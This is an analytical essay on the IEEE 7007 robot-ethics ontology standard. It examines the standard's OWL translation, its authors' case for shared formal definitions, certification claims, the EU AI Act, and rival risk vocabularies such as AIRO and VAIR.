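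The standard also doesn't specify how to build anything. A developer still has to write the norms, equip the robot to recognise when they apply, and make it act on the result. Houghtaling and colleagues add that certifying a robot would require checks on security and safety that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

Another limit is the notation, since many developers who work with ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL) instead of CLIF. OWL's main logical version, OWL DL, was designed to be less expressive than first-order logic so that a program can always finish working out what follows from a set of OWL DL statements. No program can guarantee this for first-order logic in general.

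Houghtaling and colleagues found OWL equivalents for the concepts and relations in ERAS, but not for all the axioms. Some relations, such as consent, also need a workaround because they involve three things and OWL directly links only two at a time. A developer would typically create an extra object for the act of consent and link each of the three to it. Because the translation is approximate, a robot's description could pass every check in OWL and still break one of the original axioms. The flood example also uses OWL, so it shows how developers might apply the translated version but doesn't test the full set of axioms in CLIF.

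By the time Houghtaling and colleagues published their article, the group had completed an OWL version of all five ontologies and planned to release it later. They expected applications to provide better validation of the ontologies. A team that includes Prestes has since presented one such application, a system for factory robots based on the standard, in *Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, dos Reis and colleagues, 2025).

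## The case for turning ethical principles into standards

Prestes and other members of his working group make the case for IEEE 7007 in two articles. Prestes and colleagues wrote the first in 2021, while the standard was awaiting approval, and Houghtaling and colleagues published the second in 2023. They don't set out their argument in steps, but it has four premises:

1. Soft law can guide technology where law is missing.
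2. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists need shared definitions.
3. Formal definitions can serve both public policy and working software, which lists of principles cannot do.
4. Shared terms make audits, certification and cooperation between countries easier.

The argument is fairly convincing about communication between professions but less so about conduct, because a company could use every term correctly and still build a harmful robot.

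### Prestes's own public statements

When Prestes speaks for himself, he talks more about empathy and law than about definitions. In the summer of 2018, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. Of the 979 who took part, 63% were hopeful (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*).

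Prestes replied that every field has a good side and a bad one, and that avoiding the bad one requires a culture of "AI/Robotics for good". He wanted people to empathize with others, ask whether a technology would help or harm them, and plan for harmful events, including unlikely ones. He also called for national and international laws to deal with harm to humans, other living beings and the environment. He expected that, under these conditions, AI and robots would improve daily life without damaging the environment.

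He didn't mention standards in this answer, although his working group was already writing one. Another participant, the software developer Adam Nelson, expected AI to serve "wealth aggregation for those in power" unless governance improved. Empathy offers little protection against a company that profits from harm, so the laws Prestes wanted are a better response to Nelson's worry.

By October 2019, Prestes had also warned about the manipulation of users in the digital world in an interview with UN Brazil, a concern his Affective Computing committee shared. He talks about the P7007 project in an article for business leaders. The Phi Robotics news page lists both pieces (Pittol, 2019).

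In an undated EqualAI podcast episode, Edson Prestes discusses human rights for a digital world and how to bring empathy into technology. The episode's title is about whether people can "ingrain empathy into our AI". His 2018 answer was about empathy between people, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine can have empathy.

In December 2025, he spoke at a symposium on AI ethics and safety in Vietnam, according to *Designing AI for Humanity*, a web page from the Vietnamese science prize VinFuture. In the podcast that followed, he discussed the ethical risks of current AI and the responsibility of prize nominators to look for technically excellent work that also serves humanity.

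### Can voluntary standards fill a gap in the law?

Prestes called for laws in 2018, six years before the European Union's AI Act came into force. In 2021, he and his co-authors wrote that ethical work helps clarify the effects of technology "where there is a legal void". They argued that an ethical framework also lets people anticipate uses that don't exist yet, which lawmakers find hard. In *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Filip and Pandit describe the same difficulty as a "pacing problem", in which AI changes faster than societies can legislate for it.

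The obvious objection is that companies can ignore a voluntary standard or use it for show. Lewis and colleagues review criticisms that the ethics documents companies publish serve to reduce demand for government regulation, may keep new competitors out of the market, and fail to address conflicts between ethics and profit. These criticisms are about companies' own documents, but a company could misuse an IEEE standard in the same way. For example, a robot maker could advertise that its manuals use the terms of IEEE 7007 without changing its robots.

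Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021) reports on a canvassing of 602 technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists in the summer of 2020. A majority worried that AI would still be focused mainly on profit and social control in 2030. This is evidence of what informed people feared at the time, but it doesn't measure how companies behave.

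A government can answer the objection by giving standards a role in law. The AI Act imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including risk management and technical documentation, and relies on harmonised standards to make compliance easier. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

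Golpayegani (2025) notes in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act’s Risk Management and Documentation* that companies still had neither harmonised standards nor authoritative guidelines, although the Act had been in force since August 2024. Golpayegani therefore worked from existing ISO and IEC standards, which were strong candidates for harmonisation.

The European experience partly supports the first premise, since companies still needed technical standards after lawmakers had acted. But it also shows that a standard's influence depends on its legal status. IEEE 7007 is not a harmonised standard, so the maker of a hospital robot could use it to organise its records but would gain no presumption of compliance.

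### Shared definitions and disputes about values

Prestes and colleagues wanted to help ethicists and engineers work out together how to design robots in practice. Houghtaling and colleagues add that clear definitions reduce errors in communication between people and between machines.

There is good evidence that standards are needed. Lewis and colleagues report that by February 2021 the Council of Europe had identified more than 450 AI initiatives by governments, international organisations and companies. They warn that competing standards and policies could undermine trust in AI instead of building it. Common words may also have specialised meanings. A report by the ISO and IEC committee on AI, for example, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A lawyer might assume that a "trustworthy" robot respects people's rights, while an engineer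 might only mean that it rarely breaks down.

However, many disputes are about values. In the 2020 canvassing, experts gave the difficulty of agreeing on ethics as a reason for pessimism. Lewis and colleagues mention a survey of ethics documents that found apparent agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but much less attention to sustainability, dignity and solidarity. They also note that the organisations behind such documents have varied motives, some of them incompatible.

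Suppose a care robot notices that an elderly resident has started drinking heavily. The resident's daughter wants the robot to tell her, and the resident doesn't. They may agree that the information is personal data and that the resident hasn't consented to sharing it. But they still disagree about whether safety matters more than privacy, and a better definition of "consent" won't resolve that disagreement.

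Houghtaling and colleagues can reply that they never meant the vocabulary to settle such questions. Its terms allow for norms that differ between communities, or between a family and a business. The care home could use them to record whose norm the robot follows. The benefit is modest, but people who agree on the terms can at least see that their dispute is about values.

The reply works only if the definitions are neutral, and some aren't. The working group's rule that a robot acting alone can never be responsible for a violation is a contested philosophical position. Someone who rejects it can't use the full set of axioms to state the opposing view.

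### Definitions that software can use

According to Prestes and colleagues, writing an ontology as part of a standard makes the committee's consensus more rigorous, and developers can then use the ontology directly in software. They contrast this with ethical guidelines, which can inform policy but aren't in a form a program can process.

Houghtaling and colleagues list questions that a system built on the ontologies could answer, including which norms a robot's plan has to satisfy, which access policy applied to a piece of data, and who is responsible for a violation. For example, a regulator could base a rule on the standard's definition of consent, and a hospital could use the same definition to search its records for data used without permission, a search it couldn't run using only the principle that people should control their data.

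The difference between formal definitions and lists of principles is smaller than it was in 2021, because developers can now give a language model principles in ordinary English. But two models may interpret the same sentence differently, so formal definitions still work better where the answer has to be the same every time.

A more serious problem is that the agents in IEEE 7007 select explicit plans to satisfy norms, but many current AI systems have no such plans to describe. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, describes modern models as opaque and says they can behave in ways that even their developers may not fully anticipate. Lewis and colleagues had already observed that modern machine learning doesn't lend itself to clear, readable explanations.

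The norms are also hard to locate. Developers often adjust a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training. Catapang points out that the resulting model encodes the values of those people and of the organisations that employ them. These values affect the model's behaviour, but nobody has written them down as norms that a program could compare with an ontology.

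Houghtaling and colleagues count even an industrial robot that stops when something moves nearby as selecting a plan, which suggests a partial reply. But engineers wrote that robot's stopping rule and can point to it in the code. If a learned model controls a care robot and the robot skips a dose, "it selected a plan to respect the patient's refusal" is a guess about the model. Someone would have to test it, perhaps by changing the patient's words and seeing whether the robot still skipped the dose.

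The standard remains useful for the records around a learned model. Its data categories include design specifications and verification results as well as logs. Houghtaling and colleagues also allow a human designer to provide the explanation, since the designer might have to tell a regulator why a system behaved as it did. A hospital could therefore document what the robot did, who deployed it and who investigated, even if nobody could fully explain the model's output. Developers could also write explicit norms in a separate program that checks each action the model proposes, and describe that program with the ontologies.

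### A precise term is not a test

Houghtaling and colleagues expect these systems' answers to help auditors. They also suggest that governments could store information about AI in a common format, so that one country could use another's data. For example, a regulator in Portugal might learn from a Brazilian report on a faulty care robot without first working out what the Brazilian authorities meant by "violation".

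A common format removes only one obstacle to this kind of cooperation. The Brazilian authorities would also have to be willing to share the report. Lewis and colleagues note that countries regard AI as a strategic economic or military resource, which makes them less willing to cooperate on standards.

The objection about audits is similar, because a definition doesn't specify what counts as passing. Catapang makes this criticism of the IEEE 7000 series as a whole, the EU AI Act, and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Catapang argues that they offer high-level guidance but often lack enforceable controls from data collection to daily use.

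Catapang proposes three "gates" at each stage of an AI system's development and use:

- Metric gate: the system meets numerical thresholds for performance and safety.
- Governance gate: it complies with the law, people's rights and the required procedures.
- Eco gate: it stays within budgets for carbon and water.

If a model misses a threshold at any gate, the developers keep it from going on to the next stage or return to an earlier version. Catapang doesn't claim that this works better than existing methods, and leaves the testing to a separate evaluation with success criteria fixed in advance.

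The two approaches could work together. Suppose a hospital wants no more than one norm violation per 10,000 doses that a robot delivers. The hospital has to choose and justify that limit, but it also has to define "norm violation" so that two auditors count the same events. IEEE 7007 could supply part of that definition. The fourth premise is plausible if it claims only that shared terms make an audit easier once somebody has designed it.

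### Does certification guarantee that a robot is harmless?

In 2021, Prestes and colleagues made a much stronger claim, writing that certification "guarantees that these systems will cause no harm", that people know the systems' limitations, and that humans will be accountable for their use. The passage is about certification in general and follows a description of the IEEE's Ethical Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), a scheme for certifying products and services that is separate from IEEE 7007. The claim therefore doesn't mean that conforming to IEEE 7007 makes a robot safe.

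Even so, the claim is false if taken literally. Certification can make harm less likely but cannot rule it out, because an assessor can examine a robot only under certain conditions and with the software it has at the time. A nurse may later use the robot for something its makers never intended, a part may wear out, or an update may change how it behaves.

All nine people who wrote the 2021 article also co-wrote the 2023 one, which is worded more carefully. Houghtaling and colleagues write that certification and verification would "strengthen the public's confidence" that systems will cause no harm. They also want certifiers to look beyond the standard's vocabulary and check the security, privacy and safety features that protect the system against hacking, malicious components and information theft.

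Privacy is on this list even though IEEE 7007 contains a whole ontology about it, because describing a privacy rule doesn't enforce it. A hospital could use the ontology to record that only the head nurse may open a patient's file. If the robot still had a factory password that anyone could find online, strangers could open the file even though the policy was recorded correctly. An assessor would have to try to break into the robot to discover the problem.

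The later position, which makes IEEE 7007 one component of certification, is better. Houghtaling and colleagues propose combining its concepts with ECPAIS methods. They also mention that companies have recently deployed delivery robots in medicine without thorough testing, although medical clearance is mandatory. A better certificate won't help much in such cases unless somebody enforces the requirement to have one.

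ISO and IEC have taken a different approach, which is to certify how an organisation manages AI. Lewis and colleagues describe the work on ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for this purpose. Such a certificate can show that a company follows recognised procedures, but not that a particular robot is harmless.

### AIRO, VAIR and the evidence of use

IEEE 7007 also has a competing vocabulary, the AI Risk Ontology, which Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis introduced in *AIRO* in 2022. They took its concepts from the proposed AI Act and from ISO 31000, a family of standards on risk management. Companies can use the ontology to work out whether the Act treats a system as high-risk and to produce the technical documentation the Act requires.

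To classify a system, the company describes its technique, domain, purpose, application, users, the people it affects, and the environment where it operates. For example, the proposed Act classified a system as high-risk if:

- the domain is law enforcement,
- the user is a law enforcement authority,
- the purpose is to evaluate how reliable evidence is, and
- the setting is the investigation or prosecution of a crime.

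A program can check a description against these conditions. Golpayegani later reduced the necessary concepts to five and built a tool that performs the check.

AIRO's other half describes risks. For a hospital robot, an out-of-date inventory file could be the risk source, a missed dose the consequence, and harm to the patient's health the impact. A nurse's daily check of the inventory would be a control. The company can also record how likely and how severe each outcome is. In IEEE 7007, the missed dose might be a norm violation that leads an authority to assign responsibility. AIRO's core concepts don't include norms or responsibility, so it is more useful for planning and paperwork before an accident than for deciding who was to blame afterwards.

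The same team, Golpaygani, Pandit and Lewis, has added a list of ready-made terms in *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*. It provides categories of purposes, impacts, risk controls and other matters, with entries such as "assessing creditworthiness" and "job application filtering". They label it an unofficial draft that no standards organisation has endorsed. IEEE 7007 has formal approval, but a company trying to comply with European law would probably find VAIR's terms easier to apply, since many of them closely follow the Act.

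The overlap will increase if the IEEE completes P7007.1, the working group's planned set of ontologies on AI risk. The group could reuse AIRO's concepts or link its own to them. If it does neither, companies may have to describe the same risk twice, and the standard would add to the fragmentation that Lewis and colleagues want to reduce.

AIRO's creators tested it by checking that it could answer the questions they had designed it for, and by using it to describe real cases from a public collection of AI incidents. Golpayegani's later examples include Uber's system for checking drivers' identities and VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence. The five concepts also appear in a template for AI impact assessments, a sign of practical use. The tests show that the vocabulary can represent real systems, but not that using it prevents harm.

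In 2021, Prestes and colleagues expected IEEE 7007 to have a broad range of uses, including teaching, public policy and the construction of ethical systems. The 2023 article contains illustrations but no results from a deployed robot. Barros and colleagues have since applied the standard to factory robots, but Prestes is a co-author, so their system provides little evidence of whether outsiders find the standard usable.

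Researchers could test the central claim independently, with fairly few resources, by giving several unconnected teams the same accident report. Half the teams would describe the accident using IEEE 7007, and the other half would use their own words. The researchers would then compare how often the teams in each half agree about which norm the robot broke and who was responsible.
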